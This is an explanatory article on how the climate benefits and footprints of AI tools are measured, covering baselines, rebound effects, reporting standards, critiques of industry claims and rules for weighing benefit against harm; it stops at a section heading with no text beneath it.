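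The figure of 6 million tonnes also depends on a second baseline, the electricity that the panels replaced. On 2024 averages, solar power would avoid about seven times as much carbon in Poland as in Finland. The saving also changes over time. *GHG impact assessment of vertical/cross-domains use cases* (2025), from the European industry alliance AIOTI, assesses sensors that monitor wind turbine bolts. It follows a French turbine for 25 years from 2025, using scenarios for how France's electricity will change. As a grid gets cleaner, each extra kilowatt-hour of wind power avoids less carbon, so an assessor who used this year's grid for the whole period would overstate the saving.

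Some baselines contain odd assumptions about people. The same report assesses a factory system that inspects products with cameras and robotic arms, and its calculations include the emissions from human workers' travel, waste and energy use. Counting these as savings when cameras replace inspectors assumes that the inspectors will no longer produce those emissions, though most of them will presumably look for other jobs.

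### Sharing the credit

Even with a perfect baseline, several companies may be able to claim the same tonne of avoided emissions. A rooftop solar installation needs a panel maker, an installer, often a lender, and perhaps mapping software. If the homeowner would have given up without any one of these, each company can truthfully say that the saving depended on it. When four companies each claim the full saving, they report a total of four tonnes for every tonne avoided.

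All four statements are correct. Each describes the difference one company made, and those differences don't have to add up to the total. To state its share of the total, a company needs a rule for dividing it, such as by each firm's share of the cost. Any such rule is a convention. For this reason, ITU (2022), an earlier version of a standard from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, had a separate clause on allocation between organisations.

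A buyer should therefore check whether a figure measures the difference a tool made or the tool's share of a saving. The difference is the better guide to whether to use the tool. Shares are more useful for adding up a whole industry's savings without counting them several times.

### What the standards ask for

The current version of that standard is ITU's *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025), better known as L.1480. It applies to digital technology in general, including AI. An assessor describes a reference scenario, in which the user works without the digital tool or with an older one, and a second scenario, in which the user has the new tool. *Recommendation L.1480 quantifies all usage-related CO2 impacts, including the rebound effect*, by Orange, a telecoms company that supported the standard, gives the example of remote-work software, which can lead employees to travel less or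 even to move house.

ITU (2025) asks for the "net" second-order effect, which is what remains after subtracting the tool's own emissions, and for higher-order effects such as rebound. An assessment can cover one user, a city, a country or the world. A provider can assess one tool for one customer, or everything it sells to everyone. This scope affects how much a claim shows, because a provider that assesses only some of its customers could pick those with the best results.

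In March 2026 the agency approved another recommendation, L.1520, on how AI and other digital technology can reduce emissions in other industries. It too compares a scenario with the technology to a hypothetical one without it, and adds measures such as cost and reliability. According to CADE's *ITU adopts new standard on measuring ICT impact on climate goals* (2026), the document is guidance, not a compliance tool.

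Both documents explain how to do the calculation. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development, an association of companies, also restricts who may make a claim. Global ELR's *wbscd publishes new guidance on avoided emissions* (2023) describes the council's rules as "gates", all of which a company must pass. To pass the first, a company must have published a climate strategy in line with current science, with measured emissions and science-based targets for its own operations and its supply chain. Another gate is whether the product itself fits the latest climate science. The council updated the rules in *Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025), which argues that companies should be able to show how their products reduce other people's emissions as well as their own.

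The first gate stops a company from advertising its customers' savings while it ignores its own growing emissions. This makes sense as a protection against misleading publicity, but a seller's poor climate record is no evidence against the savings, because a good heating program saves the same amount of gas whoever sells it.

Analysts can compare the emissions of two products, or they can compare total emissions with and without one of them. Suppose a video meeting causes 1 kilogram of emissions and a flight to the same meeting causes 200. A product comparison gives a saving of 199 kilograms per meeting. But if only one in 20 video meetings replaces a flight, and the rest replace phone calls or would not otherwise have happened, the average saving is about 9 kilograms. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, recommends comparing total emissions for any public claim that may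 involve effects on a market. Its *Estimating and Reporting the Comparative Emissions Impacts of Products* accepts the product comparison as a stopgap in some cases, because the data for the better method are often missing.

### May a company subtract avoided emissions from its own?

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol doesn't allow companies to subtract avoided emissions from their inventory, the list of emissions from their operations, suppliers and products. Its existing standard for supply-chain emissions has companies report avoided emissions separately.

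An emissions inventory and a figure for avoided emissions come from different kinds of accounting. The inventory is attributional, which means that it assigns actual emissions to whoever is connected with them. Avoided emissions are consequential, which means that they are the difference between what happened and an imagined alternative. A company that emitted 1 million tonnes and helped its customers avoid 1.5 million still emitted 1 million tonnes. The customers will also report lower emissions in their own inventories, so if the company subtracts the same reduction from its total, it counts that reduction a second time.

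GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) proposes making avoided emissions a standard part of company reports. Companies would publish up to four separate statements. For a company that runs AI models, these might contain the following.

| Statement | What an AI company might put in it |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory | Emissions from making its servers and from the grids that supply its data centres |
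| Market-based inventory | The same activities, after counting contracts for wind or solar power |
| Impact statement | Changes in emissions caused by its actions, including customers' use of its tools |
| Indicators other than emissions | For example, the share of its products that meet a set criterion |

Under the proposal, a company could not use a large figure in the third statement to reduce the figure in the first. The proposal defines an "action" as anything that leads to changes in emissions. That should include increases, although its example for products sold is avoided emissions. GHG Protocol has not yet decided whether the new statements will be compulsory, and plans to consult the public on a complete draft in 2027. Until then, companies that publish avoided emissions have considerable freedom in how they calculate them.

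### Counting possibilities

Some of the most widely quoted figures on AI for sustainability involve no baseline. Vinuesa and colleagues concluded in 2020 that AI could help achieve 134 of the 169 SDG targets. This figure was the agreed judgement of a group of experts, who considered whether there was evidence that AI could help with each target. They also found that AI could hinder 59 targets. The two numbers add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must be on both lists.

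The study counts each target once, whether AI could solve the problem or only help slightly. For example, a model that recognises illegal fishing boats in satellite images could help meet the target of conserving at least a tenth of coastal and marine areas, and it would count even if no coastguard ever used it. The study is a reasonable guide to where researchers might look for applications, but it does not show that AI will achieve 79 per cent of the goals or that any particular tool contributes to one.

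### How much could AI save worldwide?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *AI and climate change* that existing AI applications could reduce emissions by 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the IEA as saying that this would be about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions that year.

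The total depends on assumptions about each sector. The agency assumes that better routes and driving make transport 5 to 10 per cent more efficient, and that optimised heating and air conditioning can save around 10 per cent of energy in buildings. It applies the buildings figure only to those that already have an energy management system. The estimate leaves out any scientific breakthroughs that AI might bring.

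Data centres' electricity use causes about 180 million tonnes of CO2 emissions a year, and this could rise to as much as 500 million in 2035 if AI spreads quickly, according to the agency's authors in RiEnergia. The emissions that using AI could save are nearly three times that high estimate. The authors conclude that both the fear that AI will make climate change much worse and the hope that it will solve the problem are overstated.

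The data centres are already being built, but the emissions saving depends on millions of decisions by factory managers, drivers and landlords. illuminem quotes the agency's warning that "there is currently no momentum that could ensure the widespread adoption" of these applications, and that their effect in 2035 "could be marginal". Only 2 per cent of the money raised by energy start-ups had gone to companies with a focus on AI. The 1,400 million tonnes is a scenario, and people misquote it when they say the agency expects AI to cut emissions by that much.

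The agency has since published another estimate, this time in units of energy. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that existing AI applications could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3 per cent of global final energy consumption, again if deployment scales up. The carbon savings would depend on the fuels involved. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* says that the energy sector still isn't taking full advantage of AI, and mentions a lack of digital skills and data.

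Academic estimates can be much higher. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimate that AI could save 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes of CO2e a year by 2035 in electricity, meat and dairy, and passenger vehicles alone, two to four times the agency's figure. Their estimate includes AI speeding up the spread of low-carbon products such as electric cars and meat substitutes. That could turn out to be one of AI's largest effects, but it makes dividing credit between AI and other causes much harder. If people buy more electric cars, the cause could be a battery that AI helped to design, a subsidy, a new charging network or the price of petrol.

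### Where "5 to 10 per cent" came from

In late 2023 Google began saying that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030, roughly as much as the European Union emits in a year. The company's chief sustainability officer co-wrote an opinion article using the figure, and journalists and some academics repeated it, according to SEJ's *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof*. Google still used it in an April 2025 policy document aimed at the European Union.

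Joshi traced the references to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated the range from its "experience with clients".

A consultant's clients may well have cut their emissions by 5 to 10 per cent. But firms that hire a consultant to cut emissions are unusually keen to do it, and they get advice and new equipment along with the software. Applying their result to the whole world repeats the invented heating vendor's mistake on a much larger scale, because world emissions also come from cattle, deforestation and small workshops that no such project has reached. The IEA's similar figure of 5 per cent doesn't confirm the range, because it covers only energy-related emissions, is for a date five years later, and depends on a set of stated assumptions.

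### Joshi's check of 154 claims

The history of that figure led Joshi to examine the evidence for such claims more widely. He searched the internet for prominent reports and papers that present AI as a benefit to the climate, and chose eight. In September and October 2025 he extracted every claim in them that an AI application would reduce emissions, and recorded the type of AI and the type of evidence cited. If a claim cited several sources, he counted the strongest. He found 154 claims and published the full list.

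| Strongest evidence cited | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Published academic papers | 26% |
| Company reports and websites | 29% |
| News media, NGOs, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |

Some of the weak references were in the IEA's report. The reference for its statement that AI can avoid up to half of all wasted building materials led to the website of a company that estimates construction costs, where Joshi found no primary evidence. Its statement that a cruise line had cut fuel use by 5 per cent came from a maritime website that named no human authors.

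Of the 154 claims, 150 involved what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as models that forecast wind or recognise objects in images. The other four involved consumer chatbots and similar generative tools. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft document, and one was that an AI assistant helps programmers write code up to 55 per cent faster. Joshi found no example of a consumer chatbot leading to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Yet in the Schneider Electric energy scenarios he cites, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. He also cites David Rolnick, a researcher who has written about AI for the climate since 2019 and who says we can have traditional AI without generative AI.

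The environmental benefits of an AI tool that forecasts wind don't justify building a data centre that will mostly run chatbots, because a company can develop either tool without the other. For the same reason, a firm that sells both can't count the forecasting tool's benefits towards a sustainability label for the chatbot just because both are AI.

The percentages are based on eight influential sources and may not hold for claims about AI and the climate in general. Four of the sources came from Microsoft or one of its directors, two were chapters of the same IEA report, and the others were Google's environmental report and the paper by Stern and colleagues. Joshi left out a well-known 2019 survey of climate applications by Rolnick and colleagues because it doesn't claim a net benefit and came before consumer chatbots. Including it might have raised the academic share. He also counted chatbots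 trained on a narrow set of documents as traditional AI, along with 17 claims whose exact type was unclear.

More importantly, Joshi counted claims rather than tonnes, so a single well-supported application could outweigh dozens of trivial ones. A claim without a reference may still be true, and a published paper may have tested a model only on a computer. The press release's headline nevertheless called the 74 per cent of claims without academic support "unproven". Joshi also didn't test the mathematical models behind the global totals. He argues that weak examples cast doubt on them, which is fair where a model relies on those examples, but he doesn't show how much of the 1,400 million tonnes would disappear without the cruise line and building materials examples.

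Six environmental groups, including Green Web Foundation, Beyond Fossil Fuels, Friends of the Earth U.S. and Stand.earth, commissioned and published the study, according to the foundation's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026). The groups campaign against fossil fuels or the growth of data centres, so they had an interest in the result, although anyone can check the coding against the published list. National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change* reported that companies defended their methodology. Such a defence would matter most for figures such as Google's 6 million tonnes, where the dispute is about the baseline rather than a missing citation.

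### When the effect is harmful

Anyone who measures only savings will miss the uses of AI that add emissions. Kunkel and colleagues call these uses "AI against sustainability", whether or not anyone intended the harm. They sort AI's environmental effects into a table with four cells, simplified below.

| | The AI system itself | What people use it for |
|---|---|---|
| More harm | Electricity, hardware and waste, which work on the sustainability of AI tries to reduce | AI against sustainability, such as finding oil, spreading climate misinformation or increasing consumption |
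| Less harm | Practically empty, since every system uses energy and materials | AI for sustainability, such as monitoring forests or running a factory on less energy |

Companies have the least reason to measure the effects in the top right cell. Kunkel and colleagues point out that harmful industries can gain efficiency just as helpful ones can. Software that finds minerals can help supply wind turbine makers, but it can also make deep-sea mining cheap enough to begin.

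An assessor who counts only an AI tool's footprint can miss much larger emissions that the tool helps cause. Suppose a model that searches seismic data for oil uses 5 gigawatt-hours of wind power a year. At 20 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, its electricity causes 100 tonnes a year, and a company could fairly describe the computing as very clean. With the model's help, geologists find a field that produces a million barrels a year. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of CO2, so burning the field's output will release 430,000 tonnes a year.

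It would be unfair to blame the model for all of that, just as it was unfair to credit the mapping service with all the solar power, and for the same reasons. Perhaps the geologists would have found nine tenths of the oil without the model, which leaves 100,000 barrels. Perhaps 80 per cent of those only replace oil that other producers would have sold. The remaining 20,000 barrels still cause 8,600 tonnes of emissions a year, 86 times those from the model's electricity. Both percentages are invented, but with almost any plausible choice, most of the emissions would fall outside the model's own footprint. Moving the model from coal power to wind would have changed the total by only about 4,000 tonnes.

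Targeted advertising is harder to assess because its effects are spread over millions of purchases. Advertisers already measure how many extra sales an advertisement brings by running experiments in which a random group of people don't see it. If 10,000 people in the group that saw it buy a pair of shoes, against 9,000 in an equally large group that didn't, the advertisement led to 1,000 more sales of that shoe. At an assumed 10 kilograms of CO2e a pair, those sales would account for 10 tonnes. But some of the 1,000 buyers would otherwise have bought another brand, and the experiment doesn't measure how many, so the 10 tonnes are closer to an upper limit, at least for shoes.

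For whole industries, Kunkel and colleagues suggest input-output analysis, which combines records of what industries buy from each other with each industry's emissions. The study they cite on the digital sector's investments in oil and gas used this method. It can show where money and technology go, but not how much oil would have stayed in the ground without AI. A regulator could use it to find tools worth examining and then ask their makers for a baseline.

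Companies rarely volunteer estimates of their products' harmful effects. The World Resources Institute reviewed the claims of more than 300 companies in many industries, all of which reported that their products avoided emissions. GHG Protocol's *Many Companies Inaccurately Estimate the Climate Benefits of Their Products* notes that none had explicitly considered how its products might increase emissions. A cloud provider that did the same would publish the emissions avoided through its solar mapping without calculating the emissions added by oil customers' use of the same computers.

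## Can the benefits of a tool be set against its footprint?

Once an assessor has estimated a tool's footprint, its benefits and the harm it helps to cause, the obvious next step is to subtract. For greenhouse gases, the sum is:

**N = B × a × (1 − r) − F − H**

- N is the tool's net effect, in tonnes of CO2e a year. If it is positive, the tool reduces emissions overall.
- B is the saving that the developer claims.
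- a is the share of that saving that would not have happened anyway.
- r is the rebound, the share of the saving that people cancel by consuming more.
- F is the tool's own footprint.
- H is harm that the tool causes elsewhere, such as extra oil production.

### Two worked cases

Suppose one company sells a program that controls the heating in several thousand homes, and claims it saves 2,000 tonnes a year. Another runs a general chatbot, and claims that people who ask it for household advice, such as how to set a boiler, save 6,000 tonnes between them. These figures are invented. H is zero in both cases.

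| | Heating controller | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed saving, B | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway, a | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rebound, r | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Saving that remains | 560 | 1,680 |
| Footprint, F | 30 | 5,000 |
| **Net effect, N** | **530** | **−3,320** |

The chatbot's claimed saving is three times the controller's, yet the chatbot adds 3,320 tonnes a year to the world's emissions.

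The controller has a wide margin for error. It saves 800 tonnes before rebound and has a footprint of 30 tonnes, so it would break even only if rebound cancelled about 96 per cent of that saving. With rebound at 30 per cent, the share of the claimed saving that depends on the controller (a) could fall to about 2 per cent, or its footprint could be 18 times the estimate, and the saving would still slightly exceed the footprint. Even without rebound, the chatbot would save only 2,400 tonnes, less than half its footprint. For it to break even without rebound, at least 83 per cent of its claimed saving would have to depend on it, which is unlikely for advice that people can find with a search.

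The least certain inputs are a, r and H, because they depend on what people would otherwise have done or will do next. But a more certain input can sometimes decide the result. Outsiders' estimates of a closed model's footprint can easily be wrong by a factor of three. An error of that size hardly matters for the controller, but a chatbot with a footprint of 1,500 tonnes instead of 5,000 would have a net saving of 180 tonnes.

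Setting H to zero is generous to any company that also sells its models to oil producers. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford cite a group of Microsoft employees who examined a single deal with Exxon Mobil, which was meant to increase production by 50,000 barrels a day. The employees calculated that the resulting emissions could be more than six times the carbon Microsoft aimed to remove that year. When oil becomes cheaper to extract, demand for it grows, which Kunkel and colleagues describe as a rebound effect. In this formula the extra demand belongs in H, because a model that finds oil has no claimed saving for r to reduce. Including it in both H and r would count it twice.

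The formula describes a typical year, but developers have to train a model before it can reduce any emissions. *Toward a Time-Aware Assessment Framework for the Carbon Cost of AI-Enabled Decarbonization* (2026) therefore adds up avoided and induced emissions over several years, giving later years less weight, and calculates a payback time, the point at which total avoided emissions equal total induced emissions. Suppose training causes 1,000 tonnes of emissions and the model then saves a net 300 tonnes a year. The savings would offset the training emissions in the fourth year, or in the fifth if the assessor discounts future tonnes at 10 per cent a year. If a company replaced the model after two years, the savings would not offset the training emissions.

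### How rebound works

Economists have argued about rebound since 1865, when William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led people to burn more coal. Luccioni and colleagues apply the idea to AI and distinguish several kinds of rebound.

Direct rebound is extra use of the more efficient product. For example, a family with a heating controller may start to heat the spare bedroom. Indirect rebound occurs when the family spends the money it saves on something else, such as a flight. Economy-wide rebound includes changes in what people and industries produce and consume. For example, when many homes need less gas, its price falls and factories elsewhere burn more of it.

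Some of these wider effects are good for the environment. Luccioni and colleagues give an economy-wide example for AI: technology companies sign long contracts for renewable power, which make new wind and solar farms less risky to build. The four largest companies accounted for almost 30 per cent of all such corporate contracts in 2020.

Other effects depend on how people use the time a tool saves, and have little to do with prices. The owner of a robot that sweeps the floor might spend the free hour reading or shopping, with different environmental results. Luccioni and colleagues found conflicting evidence. One paper concluded that automating housework and workplaces increases consumption overall, while a study using Google's data found that the company's navigation app cut emissions by an average of 3.4 per cent. The two results can both be true, since a driver who avoids a traffic jam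 and a household that buys a robot may use the time they save differently.

### How much of the saving does rebound cancel?

In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) argue that rebound usually offsets only part of the energy saved. In their example, if a new air conditioner should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year but its owner responds by using 1 kilowatt-hour more, the rebound is 10 per cent. They selected studies with reliable methods, most of them American, and found that direct rebound for driving and household electricity was between 5 and 40 per cent, and usually no more than 25. Most recent estimates of indirect rebound were between 5 and 15 per cent.

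For home heating, the range is wider. London Economics' *Comfort Taking* (2024), a review for the British government, lists nine estimates of direct rebound. Two studies found no statistically significant effect, and the highest estimate, for the United Kingdom, was 70 per cent. The reviewers did not think the evidence supported a typical figure. Most of the studies concerned insulation and similar improvements, so a heating controller might have a different effect.

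London Economics also warns that many studies treat the gap between predicted and actual savings as rebound, even though the predictions tend to be too optimistic. A related mistake is possible with the net formula, because what r should include depends on how the developer obtained B. If the developer calculated B from the size of the homes and the type of boiler, r has to include any extra heating. If B comes from gas meter readings taken after the controller was installed, it already accounts for the extra heating, so r should cover only what happens outside the home.

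Estimates for the whole economy are higher. Brockway and Sorrell (2021), in *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half*, reviewed 21 studies that used computer models of an economy and found an average rebound of 58 per cent. Twelve studies using other methods averaged 71 per cent. Six of the 33 studies found a rebound of 100 per cent or more, which means the efficiency gain saved no energy or increased energy use. Economists call an increase "backfire". *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a long-run estimate of 87 per cent for Spain.

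The table shows what some of these figures would mean for the heating controller, leaving its other inputs unchanged.

| Rebound | Where the figure comes from | Net effect, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Low end of direct rebound, Gillingham and colleagues | 730 |
| 25% | Upper end of most of those estimates | 570 |
| 58% | Average of 21 economy-wide models, Brockway and Sorrell | 306 |
| 70% | Highest estimate for home heating, London Economics | 210 |
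| 87% | Long-run estimate for Spain | 74 |

The controller still reduces emissions in every row. Its footprint is so small compared with its saving that even someone who expects a large rebound could reasonably recommend it. A tool with a larger footprint might not reduce emissions in the lower rows.

Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire. They explain why lower energy prices can't cause it on their own. If American cars become more efficient, demand for oil falls, its price drops and people elsewhere buy more. But the price stays low only as long as total demand stays below its old level, so the extra buying can't cancel out the whole saving. They think it probably cancels out 20 to 30 per cent of the oil saved. For backfire to happen, greater efficiency would also have to make the economy grow in ways that use more energy. They say this growth effect has the least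 evidence.

The two reviews therefore disagree less than it seems from their figures. Gillingham and colleagues rely mainly on studies of observed consumer behaviour, while most of the studies Brockway and Sorrell reviewed simulated the whole economy. The simulations include more of the possible effects but depend more on assumptions, and Brockway and Sorrell call economy-wide rebound extremely difficult to measure. For one controller in a few thousand homes, a rebound of 30 per cent is a reasonable starting point. A company that claims to be cutting a whole country's emissions should also publish the result with a rebound of about 60 per cent.

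Rebound often makes people better off. Poorer households tend to have higher rebound partly because their homes were too cold before, and London Economics considers extra heating in such homes a good outcome. In the formula, extra heat in a pensioner's cold living room reduces the net saving as much as the same amount of extra heat in an empty garage. This is correct as carbon accounting, but it doesn't mean the controller works less well in the pensioner's home.

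### Differences between industries

*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the use of AI would change energy consumption in American commercial buildings, industry and commercial transport. The method compares the reduction in energy used per unit of output with the growth in output. For example, if AI reduces the energy a factory needs for each product by 20 per cent and the factory then makes 25 per cent more products, it uses as much energy as before, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Any further growth in output increases the total.

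They calculated that full adoption of AI would save 0.22 quads of energy a year in commercial buildings, but add 1.25 in industry and 1.12 in transport. (A quad is about 293 terawatt-hours.) The net increase would be more than three times the electricity that American data centres used in 2023. They reasoned that an office needs only so much heating, however cheap it gets, whereas cheaper freight leads companies to ship more goods.

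However, He and colleagues had no measurements of rebound from AI in these sectors, because none exist. They took ranges from older technologies and assumed a demand response of 0.3 to 0.7 in commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 in industry and transport. On their scale, energy use starts to rise when the response passes roughly 0.8. The direction of each result therefore follows largely from the assumptions, even though it held in at least 88 per cent of their simulations. Some of the evidence for transport comes from taxi apps and self-driving private cars, which may be a poor guide to lorries and freight trains.

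The study is still a good reason not to use the same rebound figure for every tool. A developer of delivery software should check whether customers make more deliveries after adopting it. This kind of check matters less for software that controls office heating.

### When AI itself becomes more efficient

Efficiency can also raise F, the tool's own footprint, if cheaper computing leads people to use more of it. If a developer halves the electricity a chatbot needs per answer and people then ask three times as many questions, the electricity used for answers rises by half.

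*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that this kind of direct rebound requires computing to become more efficient and demand to respond to the lower price. The evidence on demand is mixed. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. It found that price had fairly little influence on use overall, and people kept paying for expensive models that worked better. But when some models became very cheap and fast, people used them for far more tasks and consumed more tokens in total.

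Other evidence is weaker than it first appears, because growth in computing counts as rebound only if efficiency gains caused it. Luccioni and colleagues point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although chips had become more efficient. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) similarly concludes that better hardware and algorithms appear to have encouraged developers to use more computing power. But companies might have bought many of the Nvidia chips anyway, because models were becoming more useful, and Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that the causes are hard to separate.

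The assessor can calculate F from the tool's total footprint in the latest year, without separating the causes of its growth. Combining last year's number of users with this year's more efficient software would miss that growth.

### Can carbon pay for water?

CO2 savings are easy to subtract from CO2 emissions because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it enters the air, whereas the effects of using water and minerals depend on where they are extracted.

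Suppose a tool avoids a net 500 tonnes of CO2 a year, but its data centre evaporates 10,000 cubic metres of water. To compare the two, an assessor has to put them in a common unit, usually money. At €100 a tonne, the carbon saving is worth €50,000. If water is worth €2 per cubic metre, the water costs €20,000 and the tool does more good than harm. In a region short of water, the assessor might value it at €8 per cubic metre, which raises the cost to €80,000 and means the tool does more harm than good.

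Governments often put prices on environmental damage, which can be a sensible way to choose between projects. But the price reflects a judgement about how much the water matters, and to whom. Someone who rejects the price has no reason to accept a total based on it. Scientific measurements can inform the judgement, for example by showing how fast an aquifer is shrinking, but they can't determine how many tonnes of avoided carbon emissions would make up for the lost water.

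Two tools can sometimes be compared without putting a price on their environmental effects. If one heating controller saves more carbon than another and also uses less water and fewer minerals, it is better for the environment whatever the prices of carbon, water and minerals. The comparison becomes difficult when each controller does better on a different measure.

Harms and benefits also fall on different people. The families with the heating controller have lower bills, while the data centre may be in another country. Luccioni and colleagues mention Loudoun County in Virginia, where data centres put extreme strain on the energy supply and use a quarter of the state's energy. They also cite a study that found that 54 per cent of the minerals critical to technology came from the land of Indigenous or peasant communities. They point out that carbon offsets rarely help the people who live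 where the damage happens. The same applies to a tool's benefits, because a lower gas bill in Leeds doesn't help a village beside a polluted mine. A positive total shows at most that the people who gain could afford to compensate the people who lose, not that anyone has done so.

### Sharing a general model's footprint

The chatbot's 5,000-tonne footprint covers everything people do with it, from homework to computer code. Suppose household advice makes up a tenth of its use. If the developer assigns a tenth of the footprint, or 500 tonnes, to the advice, the savings from the advice exceed its share of the footprint by 1,180 tonnes.

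This is consistent with the earlier result. Giving the advice is worthwhile, but the chatbot as a whole still adds 3,320 tonnes unless its other uses also produce savings. The developer could fairly publish the positive figure as a result for household advice, but a label on the chatbot would have to reflect the total.

Training is the hardest part of the footprint to divide. If it accounts for 2,000 of the 5,000 tonnes, the share for household advice depends on the method:

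- 200 tonnes, if the developer divides training by use;
- 40 tonnes, if it divides training by income and advice brings in 2 per cent;
- nothing, if it argues that it would have trained the model anyway for its other customers.

The last argument may be true of each use separately, but if the sellers of every use make it, nobody accounts for the 2,000 tonnes. Dividing the footprint by use is simpler and harder to manipulate, provided that the developer discloses how much people use the model. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) attributes between 32 and 56 per cent of the footprint to training, depending on how many tokens a model handles in its lifetime, a number that no developer of a frontier model discloses.

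Open models are even harder to account for, because anyone can download and adapt them. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open models, developers may report the emissions from training the original, but hardly anyone tracks the computing used for its many adapted versions. A hospital that adapts an open model to read scans can't know how many others share responsibility for the emissions from the original training. It can at least report those emissions separately from its own.

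### Is the whole sum possible?

Falk and van Wynsberghe thought that nobody could yet calculate the net impact of AI for sustainability, because the emissions before and after a model's training and use were too hard to assess and its benefits were too different in kind from the harm. Their view is too pessimistic for a tool such as the heating controller, at least for carbon, because an assessor can see that its footprint is far below 560 tonnes without knowing the exact figure. Their view is more convincing for general chatbots, and for any total that includes water and mining.

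Züger, State and Winter take a position between these in *Impact Matters!*. They think people can hardly weigh AI's benefits and burdens against each other globally, and should examine them case by case. A case has a particular place, purpose and group of people, so an assessor can at least find out whether water is scarce there and who receives the benefit. The assessor must still judge whether the benefit justifies the burden, but can do so with better information.

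Luccioni and colleagues reject the question of whether AI as a whole is good or bad for the climate. They think it distracts from how businesses, laws and habits determine what people do with AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) tries to answer it by combining in one model the emissions from computing, the immediate effects of applications and wider changes in the economy. The model represents those immediate effects as a fall in the carbon intensity of the entire economy. A government might use such a result to plan its climate policy, but the result doesn't measure the effect of a particular tool. The heating controller would save the same amount of gas whether AI as a whole helped the climate or harmed it.

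### Four possible rules

A body judging AI tools could use these figures in at least four ways. The hospital scan reader is a useful test case because it has no environmental benefit to put in the formula. Suppose that over its lifetime it causes 5 tonnes of emissions, reads 200,000 scans and finds 200 tumours that radiologists would have missed.

| Rule | Heating controller | General chatbot | Scan reader |
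|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit: the tool must save more than it emits | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Harm limit plus a benefit: the footprint must be below a limit, and the tool must serve a sustainability goal | Passes if below the limit | Probably fails | Passes if below the limit, but only if health counts as a goal |
| Proportionality: the purpose must justify the impact | Passes | Depends on the use | Probably passes |
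| Separate reporting: publish each effect without a total | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

Under the **net benefit** rule, the scan reader fails because its net effect is minus 5 tonnes. This rule makes sense for a product sold as a way to cut emissions, but it is too strict for AI tools in general, as it would be for schools and bakeries. It also gives the makers of successful tools little reason to reduce waste. The heating controller's footprint could grow from 30 tonnes to 500, and it would still pass with a net saving of 60.

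The **harm limit plus a benefit** approach is the two-part test with an upper limit on the footprint. The assessor doesn't subtract savings from the footprint, so a large saving can't excuse a wasteful design. The limit could come from the most efficient comparable tools, which would let an assessor compare one scan reader with another. Whether the scan reader passes then depends on what counts as a sustainability goal. If only environmental goals count, it fails again. *Balancing Progress and Responsibility* (Nalini Pradeep Kumar, Bogner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 151 papers on AI and sustainability and found that healthcare was the most frequently mentioned benefit, with 37 mentions against 19 for energy management. It classed healthcare mainly as a social benefit. Many researchers would therefore let the scan reader pass, although the number of mentions shows only what they write about,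 not how large the benefits are.

Van Wynsberghe wanted public institutions such as the European Commission to make this assessment under what she called a "proportionality framework". It would cover both training a model for a task and tuning an existing model for a new purpose. She thought this especially important for projects that governments use. Developers would use software to predict a training run's footprint and stop the run if it was going to exceed the agreed amount. The assessment would also include any constant retuning a model would need as people's language and habits changed.

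The scan reader would probably pass. Its emissions come to 25 kilograms for each additional tumour it finds, roughly what a car emits in 150 kilometres, and few people would consider that too much. The case for it would be much weaker if a far smaller model did equally well.

Unlike a net calculation, this rule can take any kind of benefit into account, but van Wynsberghe gave no scale for comparing a task's value with its impact. She thought that tuning a language model to recruit staff, or to predict who is about to quit, should be forbidden because the environmental impact was too great for such a menial and ethically problematic task. This combines an ethical objection with an environmental one. Clean electricity won't make the software acceptable if it treats applicants unfairly, and the footprint of a fair system might be quite modest. The framework also concentrates on training and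 tuning, although a popular tool may cause most of its emissions in use.

Like any rule that judges tools one at a time, this one doesn't limit their total footprint. As a partial solution, Luccioni and colleagues suggest ranking uses of AI under a limited budget for energy or emissions. A government might then favour uses that serve the Sustainable Development Goals over personalised advertising. The scan reader would rank high, but somebody would have to set the budget and justify the ranking.

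Under separate reporting, the maker of the scan reader would publish its emissions, water use and minerals, the number of additional tumours it finds, and a zero for environmental benefit. GHG Protocol has proposed similar separate statements for companies. Readers could see the trade-offs and decide for themselves how much weight to give water use. A hospital comparing two scan readers could see that one finds as many tumours as the other with half the electricity.

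The disadvantage, as with Falk and van Wynsberghe's footprint condition, is that a company can comply just by publishing its figures, however bad they are. Most buyers also have neither the time nor the knowledge to weigh half a dozen figures for every program they use. But a public body would need these figures to apply the proportionality rule, so disclosure and the rule work better together than either does alone. If a product's maker advertises a carbon saving, the body could also require a positive net effect, calculated with a rebound estimate that the maker didn't choose.

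## When may a company legally call an AI tool sustainable?

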